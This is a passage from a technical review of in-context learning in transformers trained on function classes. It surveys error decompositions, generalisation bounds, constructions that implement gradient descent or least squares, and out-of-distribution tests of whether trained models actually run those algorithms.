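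Coverage therefore matters for composition too, but the data have to cover the components and the contexts in which they occur, rather than every finished function. On this view the two readings are closer than they first appear. Distance from the pretraining functions is too strict a measure of coverage, since *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* showed that transformers can remain accurate on weight vectors far from any in pretraining. Variety alone is too loose, because more diverse pretraining tasks can lower or raise the error, depending on how well they align with the test tasks. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) found this by deriving the exact error of a simplified attention model on linear regression. The same measure of alignment predicted the errors of full transformers.

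The second reading is still weakest for strict composition, where one function takes another's output as its input. Zhang and colleagues' transformers produce each prediction in a single pass, as do Pruthi and colleagues' models that output only the final string. Training on four compositions halved the transformers' error, but the experiment didn't go beyond four. It is therefore unknown whether training on forty would bring the error close to zero, or whether the model would first need a way to write down the inner function's output.

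## What can statistical learning theory prove in this setup?

The experiments described so far measured the errors of particular networks in particular settings. Theorems can cover many settings at once and give the rate at which error falls as prompts get longer or pretraining gets larger. Proving such theorems requires a precise description of how the data are generated, which the function-learning framework provides.

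### A whole prompt as one training example

The standard theory of regression assumes independent pairs of inputs and outputs. The demonstrations in a prompt don't directly satisfy this assumption, because the same unknown function produces all their outputs. Whole prompts are independent of each other, since pretraining draws a new function and new inputs for each one.

Kim, Nakamaki and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers are Minimax Optimal Nonparametric In-Context Learners*, use this fact to turn in-context learning into an ordinary regression problem. They treat the function, the inputs, the noise and the query together as a single regression input, whose label is the query's output. The transformer predicts this label using only the parts that appear in the prompt. Existing theorems about new examples then apply, with each new example being a new prompt whose task is drawn from the same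 distribution.

If each prompt counts as one training example, Garg and colleagues pretrained on 32 million examples, even though the prompts contained about 1.3 billion input-output pairs. Below, $T$ is the number of pretraining prompts and $k$ is the number of demonstrations in each.

### Noise, missing information and the model's own error

Suppose each output is $y = f(x) + \text{noise}$, where the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. Let $D$ be the demonstrations, $M$ the model's prediction for the query $x$, and $M_{\text{Bayes}}$ the Bayes-optimal prediction. The average squared error then has three parts:

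$$\mathbb{E}\big[(M-y)^2\big] = \sigma^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(x)\mid D)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(M-M_{\text{Bayes}})^2\big].$$

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026) calls the second part the posterior variance and the third the Bayes gap. The paper measures error against $f(x)$ instead of the noisy output, so its version has no noise term. The identity has no cross terms because $M_{\text{Bayes}}$ is an average over the possible functions, and deviations from an average cancel.

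Nothing can reduce the noise. The posterior variance reflects what the demonstrations leave unknown about the task, so only more demonstrations can reduce it. The Bayes gap depends on the model, so more pretraining prompts or a more suitable network can reduce it.

For example, let $f(x) = wx$, with $w$ drawn from a standard Gaussian and noise of variance 0.25, and let every input, including the query, be 1. Suppose the model has learned to predict the average of the outputs, which is the least-squares prediction. The optimal predictor is ridge regression.

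| Demonstrations | Noise | Posterior variance | Bayes gap | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.059 | 0.004 | 0.313 |

After one demonstration, perfect pretraining would remove only a tenth of the error. The gap shrinks here with more demonstrations because the predictions of least squares and ridge regression converge, but a model that used a cruder method could still have a large gap, however long the prompt was.

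The Bayes gap is defined relative to a task distribution. When pretraining uses a fixed list of tasks, $M_{\text{Bayes}}$ is the recall predictor, and a model with no gap has memorised the list. A small gap therefore implies accuracy on new tasks only if the distribution covers them.

### Constructing a transformer that runs a known estimator

In *Transformers as Statisticians*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) derived the first end-to-end guarantee for pretraining a transformer on in-context linear regression. They chose weights by hand to show that at least one transformer does well, then showed that the trained transformer can't be much worse.

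Their transformer carries out ridge regression by gradient descent. Starting from $w_0 = 0$, gradient descent improves the estimated weights step by step:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(w_t^\top x_i - y_i\big)\,x_i + \lambda w_t\right],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. Every position in the sequence holds a copy of the current estimate alongside its own input and output. An attention layer computes how far the estimate misses each demonstration, multiplies each miss by the corresponding input, and adds up the results. One layer therefore performs one step, and a final layer applies the finished estimate to the query.

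The construction replaces softmax, the function that normally turns attention scores into weights, with the ReLU function $\max(0, t)$. A prediction error can be negative, but ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the construction uses two attention heads to represent the error through the identity $t = \max(0,t) - \max(0,-t)$. A third head handles the penalty, so three heads per layer are enough.

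In the earlier two-variable example, the demonstrations were $(1,0) \to 2$ and $(0,1) \to -1$, and the query was $(3,1)$. With $\eta = 1$ and no penalty, the first step gives $w_1 = (1, -0.5)$ and a prediction of 2.5. This is the crude averaging estimate that Garg and colleagues used as a baseline. Each step halves the distance to the correct answer, 5, so the next two predictions are 3.75 and 4.375.

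To come within $\varepsilon$ of the ridge prediction, the construction needs

$$\left\lceil 2\kappa \log\frac{B}{2\varepsilon}\right\rceil + 1$$

layers. Here $B$ is an upper limit on the size of the predictions. The condition number $\kappa$ measures how unevenly the inputs spread over different directions, and is 1 when they spread evenly. With $\kappa = 2$ and $B = 10$, 26 layers achieve an accuracy of 0.01 and 45 layers achieve 0.0001, so a hundredfold gain in accuracy costs 19 layers.

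Similar constructions exist for other estimators, but they need larger transformers. Logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no label, needs a number of heads that grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, because a sum of ReLUs can only approximate its gradient. For Lasso, the number of layers grows as $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ now measures how far the penalised error is above its minimum. Bai and colleagues also imitate gradient descent on a two-layer neural network, using two transformer layers per step. Their guarantee here is much weaker, because small inaccuracies can grow exponentially from step to step, whereas in the convex problems above they only add up.

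### From the constructed transformer to the trained one

Let $R(\theta)$ be the average error on new prompts of a transformer with weights $\theta$, and $\hat{R}(\theta)$ its average error on the $T$ pretraining prompts. Write $\tilde\theta$ for the constructed weights and $\hat\theta$ for the weights that minimise $\hat{R}$ over a whole class of transformers that includes the constructed one. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, set out the argument that connects the two in a particularly clear form. It leads to

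$$R(\hat\theta) \;\le\; R(\tilde\theta) + 2\sup_{\theta}\big|R(\theta) - \hat{R}(\theta)\big|.$$

By definition, $\hat\theta$ does at least as well as $\tilde\theta$ on the pretraining prompts. So $\hat\theta$ can do worse on new prompts only to the extent that error on the pretraining prompts differs from error on new ones. The last term is the largest such difference for any transformer in the class, multiplied by 2 because the bound counts it once for $\hat\theta$ and once for $\tilde\theta$.

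A larger class leaves more room for a discrepancy. For transformers with $L$ layers, $H$ heads per layer, vectors of length $D$ and no feed-forward parts, Bai and colleagues bound the added error by a multiple of

$$B_y^2\sqrt{\frac{L^2 H D^2}{T}},$$

ignoring logarithms, where $B_y$ is an upper limit on the size of the outputs. The numerator is roughly the number of weights times the number of layers, so larger networks need more pretraining prompts for the same guarantee.

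This bound is too loose to explain the original experiments. The network of Garg and colleagues had 9.5 million weights and 12 layers, so the numerator is about 114 million, compared with 32 million prompts. If the unstated constant is 1, the bound allows an added error of about $1.9\,B_y^2$, which is worse than the error of a model that always answers 0. The bound is informative only for much smaller networks, such as the constructed one, or for far more prompts.

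### The bound for linear regression

The constructed network is small. Its width is proportional to the dimension $d$, it has three heads per layer, and its depth is proportional to $\kappa$ up to logarithms. Substituting these sizes into the bound on the added error gives a term of order $\kappa d/\sqrt{T}$. Least squares has its own error as well, because it must estimate $d$ weights from $k$ noisy outputs, each with a variance of about $\sigma^2/k$. Together, with high probability,

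$$\text{excess error} \;\lesssim\; \frac{\kappa d}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{d\sigma^2}{k}.$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ means the formula omits constants and logarithmic factors. Excess error is half the squared error minus the same quantity for the best linear predictor for each task. The tasks need not be exactly linear, but the number of demonstrations must be at least of order $d$.

The table gives the sum of the two terms for $d = 20$, $\kappa = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, with both constants set to 1.

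| Pretraining prompts | 100 demonstrations | 400 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 | 0.20 + 0.0125 = 0.2125 |
| 160,000 | 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 | 0.05 + 0.0125 = 0.0625 |
| 16 million | 0.005 + 0.05 = 0.055 | 0.005 + 0.0125 = 0.0175 |

These numbers illustrate how the terms trade off, but they don't predict the error. Quadrupling the number of demonstrations hardly lowers the bound with 10,000 prompts, but cuts it by about two thirds with 16 million.

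The terms are equal when $T = \kappa^2k^2/\sigma^4$, which is 160,000 prompts for 100 demonstrations. Bai and colleagues state that about $\kappa^2k/\sigma^2$ prompts are enough for the second term to dominate, but this doesn't follow from their bound. In this example, $\kappa^2k/\sigma^2$ is 400 prompts, and the first term is then 1, which is 20 times the second.

The two terms also don't correspond exactly to the Bayes gap and the posterior variance. The second term is the error of least squares, which is slightly worse than the Bayes-optimal predictor if the task distribution is informative.

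### Proofs of algorithm selection

In the experiments on mixtures, a single transformer handled several function classes and adapted to the prompt. Bai and colleagues prove that transformers can do this. Their proof constructs two ways for a transformer to choose an algorithm within a forward pass.

In the first method, which statisticians use routinely, the transformer splits the demonstrations into a training part and a validation part, runs several estimators on the training part, and compares their errors on the validation part. It then outputs an average of the predictors whose validation error is close to the lowest. Once the candidate predictions are available, three layers are enough to compare them and choose among them.

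Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of either 0.1 or 0.5, which calls for ridge regression with a penalty of 0.01 or 0.25, respectively. All inputs are 1, the training outputs are 2.1 and 1.9, and the validation outputs are 2.0 and 2.2. The smaller penalty gives an estimate of 1.99 and the larger one gives 1.78. Their mean squared errors on the validation outputs are 0.02 and 0.11, so the transformer uses the smaller penalty.

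For a mixture of $K$ noise levels, the error of a transformer built this way exceeds the Bayes-optimal error by at most a multiple of $(\log K/k)^{1/3}$. Halving this bound takes eight times as many demonstrations. In experiments, trained transformers did well with far fewer. After 20 demonstrations, a transformer pretrained on two noise levels came close to the optimum for each and outperformed ridge regression with any fixed penalty. Transformers pretrained on only one of the two levels were near-optimal on that level and worse on the other.

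In the other construction, one attention layer with six heads checks whether every output in the data is 0 or 1. If so, the transformer runs logistic regression, and otherwise it runs linear regression.

The exact Bayes-optimal predictor for the mixture of noise levels weights each ridge estimate by how well that noise level explains the whole prompt, without splitting the demonstrations. The validation method does split them, but it has nearly the same error when prompts are long, so we can't distinguish the two by near-optimal error alone.

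Wakayama and Suzuki study how much worse the Bayes-optimal predictor does when it isn't given the function class that a prompt comes from. They prove that, for prompts from a mixture of classes, the posterior variance is at most the minimax error of the true class plus a term that shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations. The minimax error is the lowest worst-case error that any method can guarantee on that class. This result about selecting among function classes doesn't depend on a particular mechanism or architecture. In their experiments, a GPT-2 model trained on a mixture of linear and nonlinear functions needed only a few demonstrations to come close to a predictor that was given the class.

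The theorem assumes that each new demonstration, on average, favours the true class over each rival by at least a fixed amount. This assumption fails when classes overlap, as with the dense and sparse linear functions of Yadlowsky and colleagues. If the true function is sparse, a learner that considers all linear functions also converges on it. The two classes' predictions therefore become more alike, so later demonstrations provide less and less evidence about which class is right. The extra error from not knowing the class may still disappear, but this theorem doesn't show that it does so exponentially fast.

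### Smooth functions and the minimax rate

Linear functions have only $d$ unknown numbers. A general smooth function has infinitely many, and the number of demonstrations needed to pin it down depends on its smoothness $s$ (roughly, how many derivatives it has) and on the number of input variables. The minimax rate for such functions is

$$k^{-2s/(2s+d)}.$$

For $s = 2$, halving the error takes 2.4 times as many demonstrations with one input variable and about 11 times as many with ten.

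Kim and colleagues prove that in-context learning can nearly reach this rate. They write each task as a weighted sum of basis functions that all tasks share. Their model is a deep network that computes basis functions, followed by one layer of linear attention (attention without softmax). The network learns the basis in pretraining, and the attention layer uses the demonstrations to estimate the weights. If the functions are rough but share a basis, the error can fall faster than the minimax rate for rough functions in general, because the model doesn't have to infer the basis from the prompt.

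This requires enough pretraining. Shi and colleagues' comparison lists the pretraining term in Kim and colleagues' bound as $k^{2d/(2s+d)}/T$. With 100 demonstrations and $s = 2$, this term falls to the minimax rate at about 250 pretraining prompts for one input variable and 2,700 for ten, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Kim and colleagues also prove lower bounds showing that, when the functions are rough, no method can reach the best rate with too few tasks. They connect this to the task-diversity threshold of Raventós and colleagues, but the resemblance is loose because the lower bound concerns a lack of information about the basis, while the threshold concerns which predictor further training favours.

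Wakayama and Suzuki bound the Bayes gap for an even broader range of tasks, including mixtures of classes. Their model computes $m$ features of each demonstration, averages them over the prompt, and combines the average with the query. Averaging loses nothing essential, since the Bayes-optimal prediction doesn't depend on the order of independent demonstrations. The bound on the gap is

$$m^{-2s/(d+1)} + \frac{m}{kT} + \frac{1}{T},$$

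where $s$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how smoothly the Bayes-optimal prediction varies with the prompt. More features allow a closer approximation but take more data to learn. In the middle term, longer prompts can make up for fewer prompts, because training scores a prediction at every prompt length. In the last term they can't, as only new prompts bring new tasks.

They trained GPT-2 models with different values of $k$ and $T$, and found that a formula of this shape explained 91% of the variation in the measured gap. Formulas with only one of the two variables explained 3% or less. This supports the joint dependence on $k$ and $T$ but not the particular exponents, which make the bound shrink slowly in high dimensions. With 20 input variables, $s = 1$ and the best choice of $m$, halving the main part of the bound takes about 2,900 times as much data.

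### Tasks that share structure

Bounds improve if the tasks have more in common than smoothness. Hsu and colleagues study functions of one variable within distance $\delta$ of a polynomial of fixed degree. They construct attention layers that compute the powers $1, x, x^2, \ldots$ exactly, followed by a linear attention layer that approximates least squares on these powers.

Shi and colleagues assume that the tasks form a family of low dimension $d_f$, meaning that about $r^{-d_f}$ representative functions are enough to put one within a distance $r$ of every task. The functions don't need to have a particular form. The transformer they construct stores the values of these representative functions, called anchors, at a grid of inputs. It uses the demonstrations to give more weight to the anchors that resemble the current task, then averages the anchors' values near the query.

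This is close to the recall predictor, but with a grid of anchors instead of a list of pretraining tasks. Storage could not explain Garg and colleagues' results because 32 million stored vectors are too sparse in 20 dimensions. In two or three dimensions, a grid can be dense enough for a model to predict new tasks accurately by blending stored functions.

The table compares the bounds, without constants or logarithms.

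| Tasks | Source | Term for demonstrations | Term for pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, $d$ inputs | Bai and colleagues | $d\sigma^2/k$ | $\kappa d/\sqrt{T}$ |
| Smooth, $d$ inputs | Kim and colleagues | $k^{-2s/(2s+d)}$ | $k^{2d/(2s+d)}/T$ |
| Near-polynomial, one input | Hsu and colleagues | $1/k + \delta^2$ | $\sqrt{k/T}$ |
| Low-dimensional family | Shi and colleagues | $k^{-1/3}$ | $(k^2/T)^{2/(q+2)}$ |

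In the last row, $q = d_f + 3d_x/s$, where $d_x$ is the input dimension and $s$ is at most 1. The term for demonstrations no longer depends on dimension. This improves on the minimax rate for general smooth functions only when there are enough input variables (more than four when $s = 1$).

The data requirement shifts to pretraining. For a two-dimensional family of functions of five variables, with $s = 1$, the bound's pretraining term matches its other term at about 5 million prompts if each has 20 demonstrations, and at about 20 billion if each has 100. Longer prompts require more pretraining in this bound because they need a larger constructed network. With 100 anchor functions, 100 grid points and 20 demonstrations, the network's first block has about 430,000 attention heads.

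Pretraining terms like these depend on the construction and the method of proof as well as the difficulty of the tasks. Hsu and colleagues proved an upper bound of $1/\sqrt{T}$, but in their experiments with polynomials of degree 4 the error fell as $1/T$. An upper bound only limits how large the error can be, so actual training can do much better. According to Shi and colleagues' comparison, Ching and colleagues (2026) obtained a pretraining term of only $1/T$ for smooth functions. Ching and colleagues built the regression rule into the network, which left only about $\log k$ parameters to learn.

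### Existence, training and transfer

These results concern three easily confused claims: that some transformer can perform a task, that training finds such a transformer, and that the trained transformer works on new distributions.

The constructions prove that some transformer can perform the task, usually with a simplified form of attention. Bai and colleagues use ReLU in place of softmax, and Kim and colleagues use linear attention. Wakayama and Suzuki's bound on the Bayes gap requires uniform attention, which gives every demonstration the same weight. Shi and colleagues use softmax, but in a network far wider than any in the experiments.

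The pretraining bounds assume that the optimiser reaches the minimum of the pretraining loss, so they don't prove that training finds it. Kim and colleagues say that they do not study whether it does. The assumption can fail in practice, as it did in the 50-dimensional runs of Garg and colleagues that stayed on the initial plateau. The same architecture came close to the optimal loss with a curriculum, so those runs had not reached the minimum.

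The assumption can also give the wrong prediction about new tasks. When the list of pretraining tasks is fixed, as in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, a model succeeds on new tasks only if it does not reach that minimum.

Proofs about actual training exist mainly for very simple models. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* showed that an idealised form of gradient descent finds the best weights for a single layer of linear attention. According to Shi and colleagues, Wu and colleagues (2024) analysed stochastic gradient descent for such a layer on a stream of independent linear regression tasks, and derived the number of pretraining tasks after which its error approaches the errors of ridge regression and the Bayes-optimal predictor.

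For larger networks, the evidence is experimental. Shen, Cloninger and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers as Adaptive Kernel Learners across Tasks for In-Context Learning*, trained transformers on functions of five variables that depend on only two directions, which are the same in every task. They compared the last layer's attention scores with the weights that two estimators would give each demonstration. The average correlation was 0.76 for an estimator that was given the shared directions and 0.39 for one that treated all directions alike. The transformers had learned the shared structure, but a correlation of 0.76 doesn't show that they run the first estimator.

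The pretraining bounds assume that test prompts come from the pretraining distribution, so transfer to new distributions needs separate theorems. Wakayama and Suzuki show that if only the input distribution changes, the Bayes gap changes by at most a multiple of the distance between the old and new prompt distributions. The multiple is large if small changes in the prompt can greatly change the network's output. The posterior variance may also change, because the new inputs may be more or less informative, but that is a property of the test problem and not a fault of the model.

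Letey and colleagues (2025) study task alignment when the task distribution changes. Their formula for the error of a linear attention model is exact in the limit where the dimension, the prompt length, the number of distinct tasks and the number of prompts all grow large together. In this limit the number of prompts has to grow as $d^2$, as does the number of weights in the model. The bound for linear regression implies the same scaling, because its pretraining term is small only when $T$ is much larger than $d^2$.

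The mismatch enters their formula through the covariance matrices of the task weights, $C_{\text{train}}$ and $C_{\text{test}}$, which record how much the weights vary in each direction. The exact measure is complicated, but Letey and colleagues offer a simpler one as a guide:

$$\frac{1}{d}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(C_{\text{test}}\,C_{\text{train}}^{-1}\big).$$

Suppose the pretraining weights vary in two directions, with variance 1.5 in the first and 0.5 in the second. Test tasks from the same distribution score 1. Test tasks of the same overall size score 0.67 if they lie entirely in the first direction and 2 if they lie entirely in the second. Errors are larger when the test tasks depend on directions that hardly varied in pretraining, and these are the cases in which greater task diversity can raise the error.

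Letey and colleagues also found that pretraining on exactly the test distribution is not always best. No predictor can beat the Bayes-optimal one on its own distribution, and matching the distributions makes that predictor the target of pretraining. But a linear attention model with limited data doesn't reach the target, and a different set of pretraining tasks can bring it closer.

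## Does accurate prediction show that the model has learned a learning algorithm?

The constructions in the previous section prove that some transformers can fit a function by running a known method, and trained transformers often predict about as well as these methods. Many researchers go further and claim that trained transformers learn in context by running gradient descent, least squares or a similar algorithm in the forward pass. Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, trace this claim to two observations: simplified transformers can carry out these algorithms exactly, and standard transformers' errors shrink with depth much as an iterative algorithm's errors shrink with more steps.

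Both observations are compatible with a transformer that does something else, because different procedures can give nearly the same predictions on prompts from one distribution. Prompts on which the candidate algorithms are known to behave differently are more informative.

### One attention layer as one gradient step

The best-known construction, published by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues in 2022, is simpler than the one by Bai and colleagues because it uses a single layer of linear attention. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025) gives a short derivation.

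Start with ordinary gradient descent on $n$ demonstrations of a linear function. If the estimated weights begin at 0 and the step size is $\eta$, one step on half the mean squared error gives

$$w_1 = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, x_i, \qquad \text{so the prediction is} \qquad w_1^\top x_{\text{query}} = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,\big(x_i^\top x_{\text{query}}\big).$$

In the attention layer, each demonstration occupies one position, which holds the pair $(x_i, y_i)$, and the last position holds $(x_{\text{query}}, 0)$. The layer scores each demonstration against the last position, multiplies each demonstration's "value" by its score, and adds up the results. The layer's weight matrices determine which parts of a position go into the score and which go into the value. One choice of weights makes the score $x_i^\top x_{\text{query}}$, which uses only the inputs, and the value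 $y_i$, which is only the output. Multiplying the total by $\eta/n$ then makes the layer's result exactly the prediction on the right above.

In the earlier two-variable example, the demonstrations $(1,0) \to 2$ and $(0,1) \to -1$ have scores of 3 and 1 with the query $(3,1)$. The weighted sum is $3 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot (-1) = 5$, and with $\eta = 1$ the prediction is 2.5, the same as after one gradient step in the previous section. The layer does the same multiplications in a different order, without computing $w_1$.

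Naim and colleagues warn against treating this construction as an explanation of what practical transformers do. The construction leaves out softmax, normalisation and every other nonlinear part, and stacking such layers does not automatically produce further gradient steps.

### The solution that training reaches

For this one-layer model, the proof in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* also gives the exact formula that gradient descent reaches from suitable starting weights. The tasks are linear functions with standard Gaussian weights, and the inputs are Gaussian with covariance matrix $\Lambda$. The pretraining prompts have $N$ demonstrations. Let $\hat{w}_{\text{avg}}$ be the averaging estimate, the mean of $y_i x_i$ over the demonstrations in the prompt. The trained model predicts

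$$\hat{y} = \hat{w}_{\text{avg}}^\top\, \Gamma^{-1} x_{\text{query}}, \qquad \text{where} \quad \Gamma = \Lambda + \frac{\Lambda + \mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)\, I}{N}.$$

One gradient step produces the averaging estimate, and the matrix $\Gamma^{-1}$ corrects it for the spread of the inputs. If all $d$ input entries are independent with variance 1, the correction is division by $1 + (d+1)/N$, and the solution differs from von Oswald and colleagues' construction only by this factor. If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, $\Gamma^{-1}$ also scales those directions by different amounts, which a plain gradient step does not do.

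Least squares has almost the same form. With enough demonstrations to determine the weights, it predicts

$$\hat{y}_{\text{LS}} = \hat{w}_{\text{avg}}^\top\, S^{-1} x_{\text{query}},$$

where $S$ is the average of $x_i x_i^\top$ over the demonstrations. The two predictions differ only in the matrix. Least squares calculates it afresh from the inputs in the prompt, whereas the trained layer always uses the one it acquired in pretraining.

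This makes the layer much less accurate than a full transformer. For 20-dimensional inputs and prompts of 40 demonstrations in both pretraining and testing, the formula gives a normalised error of 0.34, compared with 0.0006 for Garg and colleagues' 12-layer transformer. Even with unlimited demonstrations at test time, the layer's error would only fall to 0.12, because $\Gamma$ depends on the length of the pretraining prompts. The proof therefore gives a complete account of the layer, but doesn't explain how the full transformer reaches a much lower error.

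### What scaling a prompt can reveal

Suppose that $f(x) = 2x$, every input is 1, and $\Gamma$ is approximately 1. The average of $y_i x_i$ is 2, and the layer correctly predicts 2. If every input, including the query, is doubled, the outputs become 4 and the average of $y_i x_i$ becomes 8. The layer multiplies this by the query and predicts 16, but the correct answer is 4. Least squares divides by the average squared input, which is now 4, and gets the right answer. In general, if the inputs are multiplied by $c$, the layer's predictions are $c^2$ times the correct values.

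Gradient descent with a fixed step size has the same weakness. In this example, a step size of 1 reaches the weight 2 in one step. With doubled inputs, the successive estimates are 8, −16 and 56, each further from 2 than the last. A transformer that fails when the inputs grow is therefore not running least squares, but it could still be running gradient descent with a step size suited to its pretraining inputs.

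A different test is to scale the task weights. If the weights double and the inputs stay the same, all the outputs double. Least squares, gradient descent starting from 0, and the trained linear layer all make predictions that are linear in the outputs, so their predictions double too, and their error relative to the size of the outputs doesn't change. A transformer whose predictions don't double behaves differently from all three.

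### Gradient descent, Newton's method or a formula?

Researchers disagree about which algorithm the predictions of deeper transformers resemble. According to Liu and colleagues, Fu and colleagues (2023) found that errors fell faster with depth than gradient descent would allow. Fu and colleagues suggested that transformers may instead learn something like Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope and needs far fewer steps.

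Liu and colleagues tested this idea by measuring the precision of transformers with up to 64 layers, trained on problems with five unknown weights and 20 noiseless demonstrations. If each layer performed one or more steps of an iterative algorithm, extra layers should keep adding correct digits. The mean squared error at first fell faster than with gradient descent, but it differed little between 32 and 64 layers and never got much below $10^{-8}$. Gradient descent reached an error almost a million times smaller.

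They traced part of the problem to multiplication, which both gradient descent and Newton's method need. They proved that a single layer of softmax attention with one head cannot square numbers exactly for all inputs. When they trained transformers only to multiply pairs of numbers, an 8-layer model still had an error of about $10^{-6}$.

The limited precision alone doesn't rule out that the transformers were running an iterative algorithm. An approximate version of gradient descent would also stop improving once rounding errors dominated, and few statistical applications need an error below $10^{-8}$. Liu and colleagues' scaling test is stronger evidence against this. When they made the unknown weights ten times larger, the error of a 12-layer transformer grew by a factor of $10^8$. The squared error of a method that is linear in the outputs would have grown by a factor of 100.

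Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, considers a third candidate, in which the network evaluates the textbook formula directly. For a straight line in one variable, least squares predicts

$$\hat{y} = \bar{y} + \frac{C}{V}\,(x_{\text{query}} - \bar{x}),$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages of the demonstration inputs and outputs, $V$ is the variance of the inputs, and $C$ is the covariance of inputs and outputs. Attention can do the additions and multiplications, but the formula also requires a division.

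Layer normalisation can provide the required ratio, $C/V$. This standard component subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose earlier parts of the network produce the vector $(V, \delta C, -\delta C, -V)$, with $\delta$ very small. The standard deviation of its entries is about $V/\sqrt{2}$, because the middle entries are negligible. After normalisation, the second entry is about $\sqrt{2}\,\delta C/V$, which is proportional to $C/V$. Hagiwara built a complete two-layer network with linear attention this way.

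Hagiwara then trained ten networks with the same architecture, on data from the same distribution, to output the least-squares prediction, and checked whether the normalisation in the second layer divided by $V$. The correlation between the reciprocal of the normalisation's standard deviation and $1/V$ exceeded 0.9 in only two of the ten. The most accurate network had a correlation of 0.51. Another had a correlation of just 0.10, but its test error was 0.00074, compared with 0.00072 for a network that did divide by $V$. The networks evidently used different internal computations to make equally accurate predictions.

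### Garg and colleagues' tests outside the pretraining distribution

Garg and colleagues tested their transformer for 20-dimensional linear functions on several kinds of unfamiliar prompt. Least squares has an error of 0 in every row of the table.

| Change at test time | Error after 40 demonstrations |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0006 |
| All demonstration inputs in one orthant | 0.004 |
| Inputs from a random 10-dimensional subspace | 0.00057 |
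| Query identical to a demonstration input | 0.0005 |
| Task weights multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 2, 3 | 0.0012, 0.0008, 0.0016, 0.0278 |
| Inputs multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 2, 3 | 0.30, 0.013, 0.043, 0.58 |

An orthant is a region in which each coordinate has a fixed sign. A 20-dimensional space has about a million orthants, so the query almost always falls in a different one from the demonstrations. A method that copied the outputs of nearby demonstrations would do badly on such queries, but the transformer did not.

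In the subspace test, ten demonstrations determine every relevant output, because any further input is a combination of the first ten. The transformer's error was 0.036 after ten demonstrations and 0.0014 after 20, so it made good use of the smaller number of dimensions. When the query was perpendicular to every demonstration input, the prompt contained no relevant information, and the transformer correctly predicted a value near 0.

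The transformer also shared a weakness of least squares. When outputs are noisy, the error of least squares peaks when the number of demonstrations is close to the number of dimensions, because the fit then follows the noise. The transformer's error peaked there too, as one would expect of a model pretrained on noiseless data, for which least squares is optimal.

The model was less accurate with a skewed input distribution, in which a few directions accounted for most of the variation. Its error matched that of least squares up to ten demonstrations and then stopped falling. Scaling the inputs increased the error most. Tripling them raised it to 0.58, almost a thousand times the usual figure.

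Most of the table supports Garg and colleagues' conclusion that the model has learned linear regression with some generality. But the orthant and subspace tests mainly change how the inputs in a prompt relate to each other. Each input is still about as long as in training, so the network still works with numbers of similar size. Scaling the inputs changes those sizes, and the model's predictions then stop resembling those of least squares.

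### Distribution-independent in-context learning

Naim and colleagues turn the gap between these two kinds of success into a pair of definitions. Both apply only when the prompt contains enough demonstrations to determine the function within its class, and both require an error below some fixed $\epsilon$:

- In-distribution in-context learning requires this accuracy when the function, the demonstration inputs and the query all come from the pretraining distributions.
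- Distribution-independent in-context learning requires it for every function in the class, every query on which the function is defined, and every set of demonstrations that determines the function.

Least squares meets the second definition for linear functions, at least in exact arithmetic. Unlike Garg and colleagues' definition, the second definition does not involve a distribution.

Naim and colleagues tested transformers against both definitions using polynomials in one variable, with degrees from 1 to 6. A polynomial of degree $n$ has $n+1$ coefficients, so $n+1$ noiseless demonstrations with different inputs determine it. They trained a separate transformer with 12 layers and 8 heads for each degree. In pretraining, they drew both the inputs and the coefficients uniformly from between −1 and 1. At test time, they kept the inputs in this range but widened the range of the coefficients.

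The table gives the results for degree 1. The relative error is scaled like the normalised error in earlier sections, so always predicting 0 gives an error of 1. The last column is for kernel ridge regression with a polynomial kernel, which fits a polynomial with a small penalty on the size of the fit.

| Coefficients between | Transformer, squared error | Transformer, relative error | Kernel ridge regression, squared error |
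|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 0.000009 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| −2 and 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.00009 |
| −3 and 3 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.0002 |
| −5 and 5 | 4.29 | 0.37 | 0.0007 |
| −10 and 10 | 27.06 | 0.65 | 0.0023 |

Least squares remained exact. Kernel ridge regression's squared error grew about a hundredfold because the outputs were ten times larger. The transformer's squared error grew by a factor of 3 million, of which the larger outputs explain a factor of 100. The curves for the other degrees were similar.

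Naim and colleagues call this a cliff-shaped collapse, but the relative error rises more gradually. It is 2% when the range doubles, which might be tolerable in practice, and then climbs steadily. Any change in relative error counts against a standard algorithm, because it means the transformer fails the weight-scaling test described above. Its procedure is therefore not linear in the outputs and can't be least squares or gradient descent from 0.

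A transformer can also fail on inputs that are no larger in size than those it was trained on. Naim and colleagues trained another transformer on inputs between 0 and 1, and its error rose sharply when they tested it on inputs between −1 and 0. Garg and colleagues' model succeeded on orthants in the earlier study, but its pretraining had included positive and negative values of every coordinate.

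The failure also appeared with more complex functions. For randomly drawn ReLU networks with ten inputs, the relative error was 0.23 on familiar prompts, 0.79 when the outputs were ten times larger, and 0.77 when the range of the inputs tripled.

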